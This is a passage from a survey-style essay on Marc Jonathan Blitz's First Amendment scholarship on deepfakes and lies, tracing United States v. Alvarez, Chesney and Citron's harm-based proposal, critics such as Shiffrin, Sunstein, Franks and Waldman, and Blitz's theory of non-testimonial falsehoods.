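# Marc Jonathan Blitz and the legal scholarship on deepfakes and false speech

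## A spoken lie about a medal: United States v. Alvarez and its critics

Legal scholars in the United States disagree about whether a right to lie includes a right to fake a recording. The First Amendment to the Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and in 2012 the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* that this freedom extends to some deliberate lies. The lie in that case was spoken, and none of the justices discussed video. Since then, new software has allowed ordinary people to make deepfakes, which are video, audio or images made or altered with AI to look or sound like genuine recordings.

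Marc Jonathan Blitz, a law professor at Oklahoma City University, has written two main works on whether the Constitution protects fake news and deepfakes. *Lies, Line Drawing, and (Deep) Fake News* (2018), an essay in the *Oklahoma Law Review*, offers no definitive answer but suggests that fake news may lose its protection when it is forged as well as false. *Deepfakes and Other Non-Testimonial Falsehoods* (2020), an article in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, argues that a deceptive deepfake is more like forged evidence than a lie, and so deserves less protection than a lie does. Blitz notes in the article that most other writers on deepfakes assume that if the Constitution protects verbal lies, it also protects visual ones.

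### Coverage, protection and scrutiny

Lawyers distinguish between First Amendment "coverage" and "protection", a distinction that Blitz credits to the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. An act is covered if the First Amendment applies to it at all. Mugging is not covered, so a judge can sentence a mugger without considering free speech. Protection is the extent to which the Amendment shields an act that it covers. A newspaper report about a senator is covered, but the senator can still win a libel suit if the paper knowingly printed a damaging lie.

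When a law restricts speech that the First Amendment covers, the outcome often depends on which test the judge applies. Strict scrutiny, the hardest test, requires the law to serve a compelling interest by the means that restrict speech least. As Bhagwat explains in *When Speech Is Not "Speech"*, judges apply it when a law regulates protected speech by its content, and the government almost never passes. Intermediate scrutiny is milder and requires the law to serve an important interest without restricting substantially more speech than necessary. Courts have used it for acts that mix expression with conduct, such as burning a draft card in protest, where the government may have a reason to step in that is unrelated to the protester's opinion. The law in *Alvarez* failed both tests.

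### The case

Xavier Alvarez sat on the board of a water district in Claremont, California. He had never served in the military, but at his first public meeting as a board member he introduced himself as "a retired marine of 25 years", according to the ABA Journal. He also said he held the Congressional Medal of Honor, the country's highest military decoration.

Federal prosecutors charged Alvarez under the Stolen Valor Act, which made it a crime to claim falsely, "verbally or in writing", to have received a military decoration or medal authorised by Congress. A lie about the highest honour carried a penalty of up to a year in prison, as SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* (2012) reported. The Act did not require intent, and the ABA Journal pointed out that its wording would cover a boast on a date, an honest mix-up between a Purple Heart and a Medal of Honor, and perhaps the film *Forrest Gump*.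 The Court read the Act as a ban on deliberate lies only, but still struck it down by six votes to three.

The six justices did not agree on their reasons. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for himself, Chief Justice Roberts, and Justices Ginsburg and Sotomayor. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Kagan, accepted the result for different reasons, and Justice Samuel Alito dissented with Justices Scalia and Thomas, according to Willamette Law Online's *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Kennedy's opinion is therefore a plurality, because its four votes were the most on the winning side but one short of a majority.

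Kennedy held that speech does not lose protection merely because it is false. The government may punish a lie that comes with a legally cognizable harm, meaning a kind of harm the law has traditionally recognised. Such harms include damage to a reputation (defamation), loss of money (fraud) and injury to the workings of government, as when somebody poses as a police officer. Without such a harm, a law against lying must survive strict scrutiny.

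The Court struck down the Stolen Valor Act. Varat (2018) reviews Kennedy's reasons in *Truth, Courage, and Other Human Dispositions*. The government had no evidence that false claims lower the public's regard for military awards. It also had not shown why counterspeech, or answering a lie with the truth, would not be enough. People had found out that Alvarez was lying and met him with "outrage and contempt", and the government could put a list of medal winners online for anyone to check. Kennedy also worried that if the interest in truth were enough by itself to justify a ban, officials would gain "a broad censorial power", and he invoked the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

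Breyer gave the government more room. He reasoned that lies can do unfamiliar kinds of harm, and that a false claim to a medal may cheapen the honour without defaming or defrauding anybody. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, but concluded that the Act harmed speech out of proportion to the good it did. People lie to spare embarrassment, comfort the sick or stop a panic, and prosecutors with a general power to punish lies could single out unpopular speakers. Congress could have required proof that the lie caused some specific harm, or at least that it mattered to somebody's decision. In 2013 Congress passed a narrower Stolen Valor Act. Hudson notes in *United States v. Alvarez (2012)* that it applies only to people who lie to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit.

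Breyer applied his milder test only to false statements about "easily verifiable facts". He wrote that laws against false statements about philosophy, religion, history, the social sciences and the arts may have to meet strict scrutiny.

Alito would have upheld the Act. In his view, a false statement of fact has no value in itself, and the law protects some false statements only to give true speech "breathing space". That idea comes from the Court's libel cases, where the concern is that a writer who fears a lawsuit over every error will leave out things that are true. A speaker doesn't need this protection to say whether he holds a medal, because the answer lies "squarely within the speaker's personal knowledge". Alito would protect false statements about history, science and other matters of public concern, where "it is perilous to permit the state to be the arbiter of truth", even when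 people can find out what the truth is. *Alvarez, Part II.E*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, defends the same distinction on the grounds that the truth about such subjects is more often uncertain, and that judges, prosecutors and jurors are apt to see it according to their politics.

So all nine justices feared letting officials decide what is true about public affairs, but they split over a lie about one man's own life. Blitz concluded in 2018 that the government can ban fake news on a matter of public concern only if the story falls into a historically unprotected category such as fraud or defamation. That is a little too strong, because Kennedy left open the possibility that a ban could survive strict scrutiny, and Breyer took no view on lower-court rulings that had upheld narrower laws against lies in politics. Varat stresses that the facts were easy, since the lie was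 self-aggrandising, Alvarez sought no material gain from it, and others could detect and refute it without much trouble. He thinks it is unclear how the Court would treat an election lie.

### Why protect a lie at all?

Jonathan Varat, a law professor and former dean at UCLA, had taken up this question in *Deception and the First Amendment* (2006), six years before the decision. He starts from the strongest case against liars, which rests on respect for persons. A liar takes over another person's reasoning and uses it for his own ends, which the legal scholar David Strauss called a form of "mental slavery". Varat found the argument powerful but "perhaps not airtight". Personal charm also works on the listener's reasoning, as does a persistent used-car salesman. And the argument fits some lies much better than others. It applies more clearly to a fraudster, who targets one victim and gets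 something from him, than to a Holocaust denier, who addresses everybody. Most of the denier's listeners already know better, and many people can answer him.

Varat tested how far the government's power should go by imagining a Federal Truth in History Commission that fines people who knowingly misstate the past. He argued that even if the commission could punish only real lies, its officials might use it to punish despised speakers for their opinions. Narrowing the ban to Holocaust denial would not solve the problem, because the government may not single out one viewpoint even within a class of speech it may otherwise punish. A government able to punish all deception would invade "our rights to personal and political self-rule".

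Most of that concerns public lies, and it gives less reason to protect a man who invents a medal at a water board meeting. Shortly before the Court ruled, David Han, a law professor at Pepperdine, argued that lies about oneself, like this one, deserve some protection when they do no cognizable harm to others. In *Free Speech and Public Self-Definition*, Han (2024) develops the underlying idea, an interest in "the freedom to craft the contours of one's own public personas". Older theories of free speech valued the growth of a person's inner faculties and beliefs, while Han is concerned with how a person appears to others. The same man may be stern with his children, bland at the office and rowdy with old friends, and Han doubts that any one of these is his true self.

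Han admits that this sort of curation shades into deception. A lazy student may talk to her parents only about schoolwork, and someone who spends nearly all his time on the couch may fill a dating profile with photographs of strenuous outdoor sports. Alvarez went further by telling a direct lie, but he was engaged in the same activity, and Han argues that any serious theory that grounds free speech in autonomy must give that activity some weight. It is harder to say how much. Han concedes that the interest has fuzzy boundaries and, read broadly, is present almost everywhere. A man who invents a medical degree to win patients is also crafting a persona, so the argument still needs an account of harm to set its limits.

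In *High Value Lies, Ugly Truths, and the First Amendment*, University of Denver law professors Alan Chen and Justin Marceau question the usual assumption, which Alito shared, that the law protects liars only to shelter people who tell the truth. Some lies bring facts to light, as when an undercover reporter lies about who he is to see what his hosts would otherwise hide. Chen has since argued that even fake news has First Amendment value, because the state should have limited power over how people emotionally experience ideas and facts.

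The critics' most important point for deepfakes comes from a 2018 article on the classification of lies, which Blitz quotes: "some degree of harm is inextricably wedded to the very act of lying". Nearly every lie that somebody believes leads that person to rely on it. If any harm at all were enough to remove protection, the Constitution would protect only lies that nobody believed. Kennedy's list of traditional harms avoids this result, but only as long as judges keep the list short.

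### Shiffrin and Sunstein

Seana Shiffrin, a philosopher and legal scholar at UCLA, thinks the justices were looking for the wrong kind of harm. They looked for injuries to specific people and did not consider the damage lies do to trust in general. Her book *Speech Matters* (2014) is about testimony, which for philosophers includes any case of one person telling another something. Nobody can look directly into another person's mind, and sincere speech is the most precise way to learn what is there. Lies, she writes in a passage that Blitz quotes, "undercut the warrants we have to accept each other's testimonial speech". They do so even when no one loses money or reputation, and where lying is common, people have less reason to believe true statements as well.

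Shiffrin also rejects Kennedy's reason for applying strict scrutiny, which was that the Stolen Valor Act restricted content. On her view, the Act left Alvarez free to say that he had won the medal if he believed it, even by mistake, or if he let his audience know that he didn't, for instance by using a sarcastic tone or publishing the story as fiction. In Blitz's paraphrase, the Act compelled sincerity rather than silence. This is a good answer to the charge that any ban on lying censors ideas, but a weaker defence of this Act, which demanded sincerity only about medals. Varat's worry about a law that singles out one lie seems to apply here too.

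Shiffrin wants courts to apply a modified form of intermediate scrutiny to laws against lying because of the risk of political abuse. She denies that punishing a lie like Xavier Alvarez's would violate any right of self-definition. But, as Varat reports, she thinks the law should accommodate such lies anyway, out of tolerance and a concern for social inclusion, so Alvarez might have gone free under her theory as well.

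Shiffrin's remaining disagreement with Varat is partly about how people behave. She argues that counterspeech can condemn a lie but cannot dispel the impression that the law lets each person decide whether to lie, and that regulation, if it worked, would do more for trust. Varat doubts that regulation would have much effect. He thinks a ruling that spares Alvarez punishment is more likely to stir up contempt for liars than to produce more of them.

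Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, keeps more of the *Alvarez* framework but thinks it is out of date. In 2020 he wrote that 2012 "seems like a generation ago". People could expose Alvarez by checking his story. Since then, propagandists have learned to use bots, programs that post automatically, to make one person's falsehood look like the opinion of thousands, and social media companies run algorithms that favour whatever draws attention. Under Sunstein's test, as Blitz describes it, the government may restrict a falsehood if officials can show that it threatens serious harm that they cannot avoid in a way that protects speech better. The harm need not be one the law has traditionally recognised, and can include damage to people's means of finding out what is true. Judges would also consider the speaker's state of mind and the size and likelihood of the harm.

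This is closer to Breyer than to Kennedy, and Chen and Marceau's objection makes a great deal depend on what counts as "serious". Sunstein differs from the other scholars in how he treats the medium. In his book *Liars* (2021) he calls deepfakes "more credible than merely verbal representations" and, in a sense, self-authenticating, since some part of the mind stays convinced even after the viewer has dismissed what he saw. He therefore thinks the government may be able to regulate a deepfake even where it could not punish someone who made the same claim in words. For Sunstein the difference is one of degree, because people believe a fake video more readily and so it does more harm. Blitz agrees that the two deserve different treatment, but his argument about fabricated evidence shows that he draws the distinction on different grounds.

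### Blitz on words alone

Blitz sides with the Court on the boast itself. Like Varat and Han, he thinks speakers must keep control of their own words, including the power to say false things. He accepts Shiffrin's point that lies damage the practice of testimony, but thinks society may have to tolerate that damage because the alternative is to let officials decide what people say about themselves.

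His other reason concerns listeners. People have always lied, and adults know that a stranger may be lying to them. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1945 that under the First Amendment each person must act as his own "watchman for truth", and Blitz thinks people can bear that burden when the possible falsehood is in someone's words.

He holds this position tentatively. He writes that it "may be the case, perhaps" that the Constitution has to protect many verbal lies, and he says that listeners could cope with them at least before the age of disinformation campaigns on social media. He leaves open whether *Alvarez* should govern the falsehoods that such campaigns amplify. In 2018, Blitz had examined several proposals for letting the government regulate more lies, including lies that manipulate listeners for the speaker's ends and lies that trade on expert knowledge the audience lacks. He doubted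 that any of them would change much in practice. Both of his reasons for protecting the spoken lie assume that the audience knows who is speaking, so a neighbour at the water board could discount the story of the medal because it came from Alvarez.

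## Chesney and Citron's proposal: judge deepfakes by the harm they do

Unlike Alvarez's boast, a deepfake hides the liar's part in making it. The law professors Bobby Chesney of the University of Texas and Danielle Citron, then at Boston University, pointed out this concealment in *Deep Fakes*. They posted a first version online in July 2018, and the *California Law Review* published the article in 2019. They treat deepfakes as speech and want the law to act against particular harmful uses and leave the rest alone.

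### Benefits, harms and two kinds of decay

The word "deepfake" first referred to sex videos with celebrities' faces inserted. Chesney and Citron widened it to "the full range of hyper-realistic digital falsification of images, video, and audio". Their definition requires realism but not deceit, so it covers a film studio's special effects as well as a forged confession.

Chesney and Citron open with the example of Emma González, a survivor of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida. In 2018 she appeared in a *Teen Vogue* video tearing up a shooting target, and someone altered a still image so that she seemed to be tearing up the Constitution. Many people believed the fake, even though it was crude, reporters worked to debunk it, and the original was easy to find. Chesney and Citron warned that later victims might have none of these advantages. They also expected deepfakes to spread fast,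 citing a study of 126,000 news stories on Twitter that found users were 70 percent more likely to retweet false stories than accurate ones.

Chesney and Citron also took the benefits of deepfakes seriously. A history teacher could show a dead statesman addressing the class, and a law lecturer could redub a war film so that a commander and her legal adviser discuss the laws of war. Satirists could put absurd words in politicians' mouths. People who have lost their speech to ALS, a disease that causes paralysis, could talk in their own voices again.

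The harms to individuals include extortion, faked kidnappings and sabotage by rivals. Someone might release a compromising video of a young athlete just as a professional league begins its draft. Even if the teams soon learn that the video is fake, they have already picked other players, and the athlete may have lost millions of dollars. Chesney and Citron call such a moment a "decisional chokepoint"; an election is another example. They also feared that deepfakes would harm society by causing riots, diplomatic crises and panics over invented missile strikes, and by making news organisations too wary of fakes to report real events promptly.

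Chesney and Citron divide the wider damage into truth decay, in which people believe fakes and lose the shared facts that public debate needs, and trust decay, in which people stop believing genuine recordings. Trust decay gives wrongdoers what they call the liar's dividend. For example, a politician recorded taking a bribe can dismiss the real tape as a deepfake. The dividend grows as the public learns more about deepfakes, so a campaign to teach people scepticism increases it, even though the campaign restricts nobody's speech.

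### From expression to harm

Chesney and Citron think a general ban on deepfakes would be unwise, even before they consider whether it would be constitutional, because it would forbid routine touching-up and discourage experiments in art, science and teaching. A legislature could narrow the ban to creators who intend to deceive and who cause serious harm, but they still worry about how officials would use it. Because a video maker's intent is often unclear, a prosecutor who dislikes a satirist's politics could treat a parody of the governor as an attempt to deceive, which would discourage other satirists.

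Chesney and Citron treat deepfakes as expression, even when their makers know them to be false, so the same precedents apply as for other falsehoods, chiefly the libel case *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and *Alvarez*. They conclude that a flat ban would probably fail, but that the government has considerable room to punish deepfakes that do certain kinds of harm. Their list includes fraud, defamation of private persons, true threats (serious threats of violence), incitement to imminent lawbreaking, and speech that forms part of a crime such as blackmail. They slightly overstate *Alvarez* when they report a consensus that strict scrutiny applies to laws against falsehoods about politics and history, because Breyer wrote only that it might.

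Laws against impersonating officials, one example on their list, come close to Blitz's later argument. These laws are largely uncontroversial. Drawing on the free-speech scholar Helen Norton, Chesney and Citron explain that a lie about who is speaking stops listeners from judging how far to trust what they hear. This objection concerns the form of the deception as well as its consequences, but they use it to justify one exception and do not build a general theory on it.

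Blitz names three other writers who start by treating deepfakes as protected speech. Nina Brown describes making deepfakes as an activity the First Amendment protects. Russell Spivak concludes that any regulation must fit one of the categories of unprotected speech. Shannon Reid looks for a way for privacy suits to overcome the defence that the deepfake is protected.

### Which remedies would work?

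Even where the Constitution allows a remedy, Chesney and Citron doubt that it will be used against many wrongdoers. To sue, a victim has to find out who made the video, and a careful creator can post it anonymously or from abroad. A lawsuit is also expensive and draws attention to something the victim would like people to forget.

If the victim can find a defendant, she can bring several claims under existing law, but most have gaps. Copyright in a photograph usually belongs to whoever took it, so a copyright claim helps her mainly if the creator used a selfie, and the creator may still argue fair use. Defamation requires a damaging falsehood, and a public figure must also prove that the creator knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was. A related claim, "false light", covers recklessly giving the public a harmful false impression of someone. The right of publicity applies when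 somebody uses a person's likeness for commercial gain, which few makers of deepfakes do. A claim for disclosing private facts is weak if the creator took the victim's face from a public photograph. Chesney and Citron see more promise in a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which requires "extreme and outrageous conduct". They think a humiliating sex video would probably qualify.

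Suing the website is even harder, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects online platforms from most suits over what their users post. Chesney and Citron would let a platform keep that protection only if it took "reasonable steps" to prevent illegal uses. They concede that companies worried about being sued might then delete lawful speech. To limit that risk, they suggest capping damages, giving the new rule an expiry date, and requiring victims to notify the platform before they sue.

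Criminal law avoids some of these problems, since prison deters people who have no money to lose and the police have better means of tracing offenders. Federal cyberstalking is punishable by up to five years in prison, and several states punish online impersonation that aims to harm or defraud. But police forces have often neglected online abuse, and a foreign intelligence officer has little to fear from an American indictment.

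Chesney and Citron were not much more hopeful about technical remedies. They quoted Hany Farid, an expert in detecting forged images, who thought a conclusive test for fakes was decades away. They also predicted that companies would sell "immutable life logs", continuous records of a customer's movements and words that could disprove a deepfake. They worried that employers might demand the logs and that anyone who refused to keep one would seem to have something to hide.

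### A sexual deepfake that deceives nobody

If a man makes a sex video with a classmate's face and prints "fake" across every frame, he deceives no one but still harms her.

Most of the harm that Chesney and Citron see in fake sex videos does not depend on deceiving viewers. In their view, such a video forces its victim into "virtual sex", reduces her to an object for others to use, and conveys that anyone may abuse her at will. She may feel humiliated and afraid whether or not the creator meant her to. One online forum for fake sex videos of female celebrities gathered more than 100,000 users, who presumably knew the videos were fake. Labeling a video as fake would probably reduce only the damage to the victim's job prospects, which Chesney and Citron also stress.

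The label weakens her legal position, though. Defamation and false light both depend on a false impression, so she would have to rely mainly on emotional distress. If she is famous, even that claim may fail. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a public figure cannot recover damages for the distress a parody causes unless it contains a false statement of fact, made knowingly or recklessly. A court might well distinguish a sex video from a magazine parody, but it would have to explain why she can recover for her distress when Falwell could not.

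Mary Anne Franks of the University of Miami and Ari Ezra Waldman of New York Law School think cases like this expose a general fault in free-speech thinking. In their 2019 paper, *Sex, Lies, and Videotape*, they reject three beliefs they call delusions, namely that truth wins in open debate, that counterspeech is the best answer to harmful speech, and that even modest regulation ends up silencing minorities. They challenge the first with research on the "illusory truth effect", in which people who meet a falsehood repeatedly, even in a correction, become more likely to remember it as true. They answer the third by arguing that a lack of regulation also silences people, because when any photograph can become material for abuse, its targets, who are disproportionately women, withdraw from public life. On one website for sexual images posted without consent, 378 of 396 posts showed women.

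Franks and Waldman's point about counterspeech bears most directly on the labelled video. They compare a sexual deepfake to publishing someone's nude photograph, home address or sexual orientation. All of these can be true, so the wrong cannot lie in the falsehood, and no reply from the victim could undo it. But they also describe deepfakes as fundamentally "deliberately deceptive speech", which does not fit a video labelled as fake.

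They are less persuasive about the abuse of power. They reply to civil libertarians that past bad laws do not make a careful law impossible, and that powerful groups also benefit when the state does nothing. This rebuts the claim that regulation always backfires, but it does not address Chesney and Citron's worry about prosecutors choosing which political videos to pursue. The reply works better for a narrow law on sexual images, because such a law gives officials fewer political speakers to choose from.

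Blitz's theory gives the classmate little help because it concerns deception. He accepts that distress may count as a legally cognizable harm under *Alvarez*, but his example is a fake video of a missile attack, which frightens only people who believe it. He generally prefers a duty to label deepfakes as the remedy, and the video she objects to already has a label. Her complaint is about consent and dignity, and it would be much the same if every viewer knew the video was fake.

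Congress has since made consent the central question for intimate images. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish such images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Platforms must also give victims a way to report the images. They must remove the images and any copies within 48 hours, according to a September 2026 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) notice that appeared in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026). Victims can complain to the FTC if a platform fails to act, and in May 2026 the agency sent warning letters to a dozen websites. The Act still reflects some of the older concern with deception, because it defines a "digital forgery" as an image that a reasonable person could not distinguish from an authentic one. A court may therefore have to decide whether a prominent label takes a video outside the law.

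New deepfake legislation continues to draw constitutional objections. In June 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved another bill on reporting deepfakes for removal, although a few senators raised First Amendment concerns, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*. The following month Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a Minnesota law against "nudification" technology, which undresses people in photographs. Masnick (2026), writing on the blog Techdirt, condemned the apps but called the law "ridiculously overbroad" and plainly unconstitutional. The suit challenges a state ban on a tool, so it does not directly threaten the federal Act, which covers the sharing of images.

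### Blitz's objection

In his article, Blitz thanks Chesney and Citron for their suggestions, and they thank him for his in *Deep Fakes*. He takes much of his account of the dangers from them, including invented attacks, defamation and blackmail, and he adopts their distinction between truth decay and trust decay. He agrees that harm-based law can deal with many deepfakes but argues that it cannot deal with trust decay.

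The liar's dividend comes from the combined effect of many fake videos. Blitz imagines a man who fakes a clip of himself shaking hands with a president he never met, or standing on a mountain he never climbed. The clip defames nobody and costs nobody money, so it does no harm that counts under Kennedy's test in *Alvarez*. But it gives viewers one more reason to doubt the next recording they see, which may be genuine evidence of a crime.

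Blitz rejects extending the test to count a fake recording as harmful because it weakens trust in recordings. A judge could argue for this by analogy with posing as a police officer, which is on Kennedy's list of harms because it weakens trust in government. But ordinary lies weaken trust in what people say, as Shiffrin argued, so a definition of harm that included loss of trust would cover nearly every lie.

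*Destined to Deceive*, a later student article in the *Michigan Law Review*, has the same difficulty. It recommends making people liable for political deepfakes when the harm was foreseeable. A court would look at all the circumstances and ask what a reasonable person in the creator's or sharer's position would have expected, rather than how a reasonable viewer would interpret the video. This test, borrowed from accident law, is a sensible way to separate a malicious forger from a careless satirist, but it does not settle which harms count. Anyone can foresee that fakes in general make people doubt recordings, but hardly anyone could say how much doubt their own video will add.

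Blitz's objection is sound, but it doesn't weaken the harm approach for fraud, blackmail and the other wrongs on Chesney and Citron's list. The objection is also hard for his own theory to meet. He says trust decay arises "from the very existence of deepfakes" and the ease of making them. A law against deceptive deepfakes might slow that decay, but lawful parodies, film effects and public warnings would still remind people that any recording could be fake.

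## A faked video of the medal ceremony: Blitz's argument

Blitz's alternative to the harm-based approach starts from how a deepfake deceives people. Blitz imagines that Xavier Alvarez, unwilling to rely on his word alone, fakes proof. Alvarez hangs a fake Medal of Honor around his neck. Then he builds a website that looks like an official register of medal winners and adds his name to an otherwise accurate list. Finally, he makes a deepfake in which President Ronald Reagan describes his bravery and gives him the medal, and inserts the clip among genuine footage of Reagan giving medals to other people. A viewer who recognises one of the real winners may assume that all the footage is real.

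In 1994, a film studio used special effects to show President Lyndon Johnson giving the medal to Forrest Gump. Alvarez would now need only software to make a similar video of himself. Blitz asks whether the right to lie also covers the medal, the register and the video, which Alvarez's audience could examine without having to trust him.

### The 2018 essay: forging the source

Blitz first approached the question through fake news. Shortly before the 2016 presidential election, a website called the *Christian Times Newspaper* falsely reported that tens of thousands of fake ballots were stored in an Ohio warehouse to swing the result. It was not a real newspaper; a recent college graduate had set up the site to make money. Readers who would have doubted a stranger's claim about ballots might have believed the same claim from a newspaper.

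People can check very little of public life for themselves, so they depend on journalists, scientists and recordings. Blitz suggested that the government should have more power over a falsehood disguised as one of these sources than over false words. Someone who doubts a tweet can wait for video of the event or for reports from several news organisations. If forgers can fake the video and the reports, she has nothing to check the tweet against. Blitz would therefore not always require the government to prove that a forgery did further harm, just as it need not prove financial loss when a man poses as a police officer. In his view, a speaker who is asked why anyone should believe him could give a false explanation, but would have no right to reply by "creating an illusion".

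Blitz called the proposal tentative. Courts would have to separate the content of speech from its source or medium, which is hard in a case like the *Christian Times*. The site did not use a real newspaper's name, and a website's design seems as much a part of its expression as the artwork on a book cover. A man who invents vivid details of a riot he never saw also makes a false account seem reliable, but he does it with words. Blitz also warned that a broad power to regulate forgery could restrict filmmakers who use the same software honestly, and that no law can make people pay attention to reliable sources.

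### Three analogies for a deepfake

In the 2020 article Blitz compares deepfakes to counterfeit surroundings, to fiction and to false testimony.

Blitz's example of counterfeit surroundings is a 2002 incident in a Las Vegas hotel, where a couple walked into their room and found what looked like a corpse in a pool of blood. Security guards questioned them about the murder until the actor Ashton Kutcher revealed that they were on a hidden-camera television show. The couple sued. Blitz thinks that the show was speech but that the trick on the couple probably was not, because it worked only if they did not realise that someone had staged the scene. He argues that nobody has a free-speech right to make another person hallucinate, and that a fake on a screen can have the same effect. For example, a stranger might make a video call with the face and voice of the victim's college friend, or a hacker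 might replace the live feed from a neighbourhood security camera.

Fiction is at the other extreme. Audiences know that *Forrest Gump* is fictional, and its makers claim credit for it, so a deepfake used in the same way has full protection unless it commits a recognised wrong such as defamation. But some artists need to deceive. Orson Welles frightened radio listeners in 1938 by performing *The War of the Worlds* as a news bulletin.

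Blitz rejects the usual comparison with false testimony because viewers take what a faked clip of the medal ceremony shows for a record made by a camera. He thinks this changes the clip's constitutional status, even though it resembles a lie in that viewers know somebody posted it on YouTube.

### Being told and seeing for oneself

Blitz takes his central distinction from epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge. A testimonial belief is one a person forms by accepting what someone tells her. An airline passenger who believes she has landed in Chicago because the pilot said so has a testimonial belief, but not if she recognises the skyline through the window or reads her location off her phone. Similarly, a friend's boast that he was at the last game of the 2016 World Series is testimony, while his time-stamped video of the game is evidence for the boast.

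Blitz calls fabricated evidence of this kind a non-testimonial falsehood. The term covers a forged register or a false GPS record as well as a deepfake, so the theory does not depend on AI. Video is non-testimonial because it is a machine's record, like a thermometer reading, and because watching it feels like seeing the event from where the camera stood.

Other parts of the Constitution use a version of this distinction. The Fifth Amendment stops the government from forcing a defendant to testify against himself, but not from taking his blood. Blitz concedes that free-speech law has no such rule, and that courts ask whether an act is expressive rather than testimonial.

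Blitz gives two reasons for adding the distinction. The first is that a speaker's right to describe himself doesn't give him control over other evidence about him. If a man claims a Purple Heart, his listeners can talk to soldiers from his unit, consult army records or look for film of the battle. The second is that audiences are less used to doubting instruments than doubting strangers.

The line is less sharp for a posted video than for a view from a plane. Someone who watches the Reagan clip online relies on both the camera and whoever says where the clip came from, so her belief rests partly on testimony even when the recording is genuine.

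### The register that liars may not forge

Blitz's best legal support is that Justices Kennedy and Breyer both relied in *Alvarez* on the idea of a public list of medal winners. Kennedy wrote that such a list would make it "easy to verify and expose false claims". Blitz points out that this works only if liars are barred from forging the list. No justice discussed a forged list, but Kennedy's and Breyer's opinions both accept laws against impersonating the government, and Blitz infers that the whole Court would let Congress ban a fake one.

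Kennedy explained such laws by saying that impersonation threatens "the integrity of Government processes". Blitz thinks this leaves out the nature of the deception. A doubtful listener could check a lie against the register, but not if the register itself is forged.

To extend the point beyond government, Blitz draws on Robert Post, a First Amendment scholar. Post argues that the Amendment protects speech when the relationship between speaker and audience is "dialogic and independent", meaning that the audience expects to question what it receives. A ship's navigator, by convention, depends on a chart rather than debating it, so the law protects his reliance and gives nobody a right to falsify the chart. In 1983 a federal appeals court let a suit over a flawed chart go ahead without raising any free-speech concern.

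However, speech can be protected even when people depend on it. Blitz's 2018 essay mentions *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, in which another appeals court refused to hold the publisher of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* liable under product law for describing dangerous mushrooms as safe to eat. Readers depend on that book much as navigators depend on a chart. The case did not involve a deliberate forgery, so it does not refute Blitz, but it suggests that an audience's trust is not enough for courts to treat information as unprotected.

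Blitz extends his argument from charts to video by drawing on the philosopher Regina Rini. She calls recordings an "epistemic backstop" because they can settle disputes between witnesses and deter people from lying, which is one reason reformers wanted police to wear body cameras. Security advisers likewise tell employees who receive a suspicious email to contact the sender directly, but this helps less if the caller's face and voice can also be faked. Blitz concludes that video can help people verify other facts, as the register helps them verify claims about medals.

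He adds that a right to share a record does not imply a right to falsify it. People may share a *Wall Street Journal* article, for example, but may not forge an edition of the paper and sell it as real. The Supreme Court has protected a radio station that played an illegally intercepted phone call. Blitz thinks it did so because the recording itself carried information, whether or not the station asserted anything. A falsified tape would not provide that information. For Blitz, a deepfake that passes as a recording contains two lies, one about the event and one about the source of the evidence.

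The argument is strong for the register but weaker for video. Kennedy's concern for the integrity of government explains why Alvarez may not forge an official list, but it doesn't cover a private person's home movie. The example is also too easy because Reagan appears in the video, and Blitz thinks the government could almost certainly punish someone who passes off a fake speech by an official as real, even under Kennedy's approach. A fake clip of old comrades toasting Alvarez's courage would test the theory better, since no official appears in it. To justify a law against that clip, Blitz would have to draw on Post and Rini as well as *Alvarez*.

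Blitz would still give such a clip some protection. Because people also use the same software to make art and political arguments, he would have courts apply intermediate scrutiny to most deceptive deepfakes.

### Unearned medals in court

Federal appeals courts have decided similar cases about wearing unearned medals, which federal law once banned along with lying about receiving them. In *United States v. Hamilton* (2012), the Fourth Circuit upheld the ban on wearing them, distinguishing *Alvarez* on the ground that "speech may not effectively counter that which a person sees". In *United States v. Swisher* (2016), the Ninth Circuit struck that ban down. It reasoned that a man who wears a medal sends a message about himself, just as Alvarez did, and that the message has the same protection when it is false.

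Blitz sides with the Fourth Circuit. He imagines the government giving its heroes identity cards instead of medals. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the draft-card case, the Supreme Court stated that a ban on forging draft documents was "clearly valid", and Blitz sees no reason to treat medals differently when they serve the same purpose. He also notes that making an unauthorised Medal of Honor is still a federal crime. If wearing a false medal were protected expression, the Constitution should also give some protection to making one, much as it protects both making and showing a film, but few people think it does.

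*Hamilton* supports Blitz's result more clearly than his theory. The Fourth Circuit reasoned that a visible lie is harder to answer, which is a claim about how well counterspeech works. Sunstein could accept that claim without treating fabricated evidence as a separate category. The Ninth Circuit's view also has some merit, because a sceptic can look a man up in the same register whether he wears a medal or only boasts about one.

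### If everyone knows that video can be faked

Post's test depends on social conventions, which change. Once people know that anybody can fake a video, they may come to question recordings as they question words. Video would then count as ordinary speech, and a viewer who trusted it would be responsible for being deceived.

Blitz had answered an early version of this objection in 2018. If people stop trusting recordings, he wrote, they are left with verbal reports, which are even easier to falsify. In 2020 he added a legal answer. He borrowed the idea of equilibrium adjustment from Orin Kerr, a scholar of the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Kerr argues that when technology upsets the balance between privacy and policing, courts change the rules to restore it. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), police outside a house had used a thermal imager to detect heat inside it.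 The Supreme Court required a warrant, so that new equipment would not reduce the privacy of the home. In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), a man had hidden a marijuana garden behind a high fence. The Court let the police look down from a plane without a warrant, so that private space would not grow until the police had nowhere to look.

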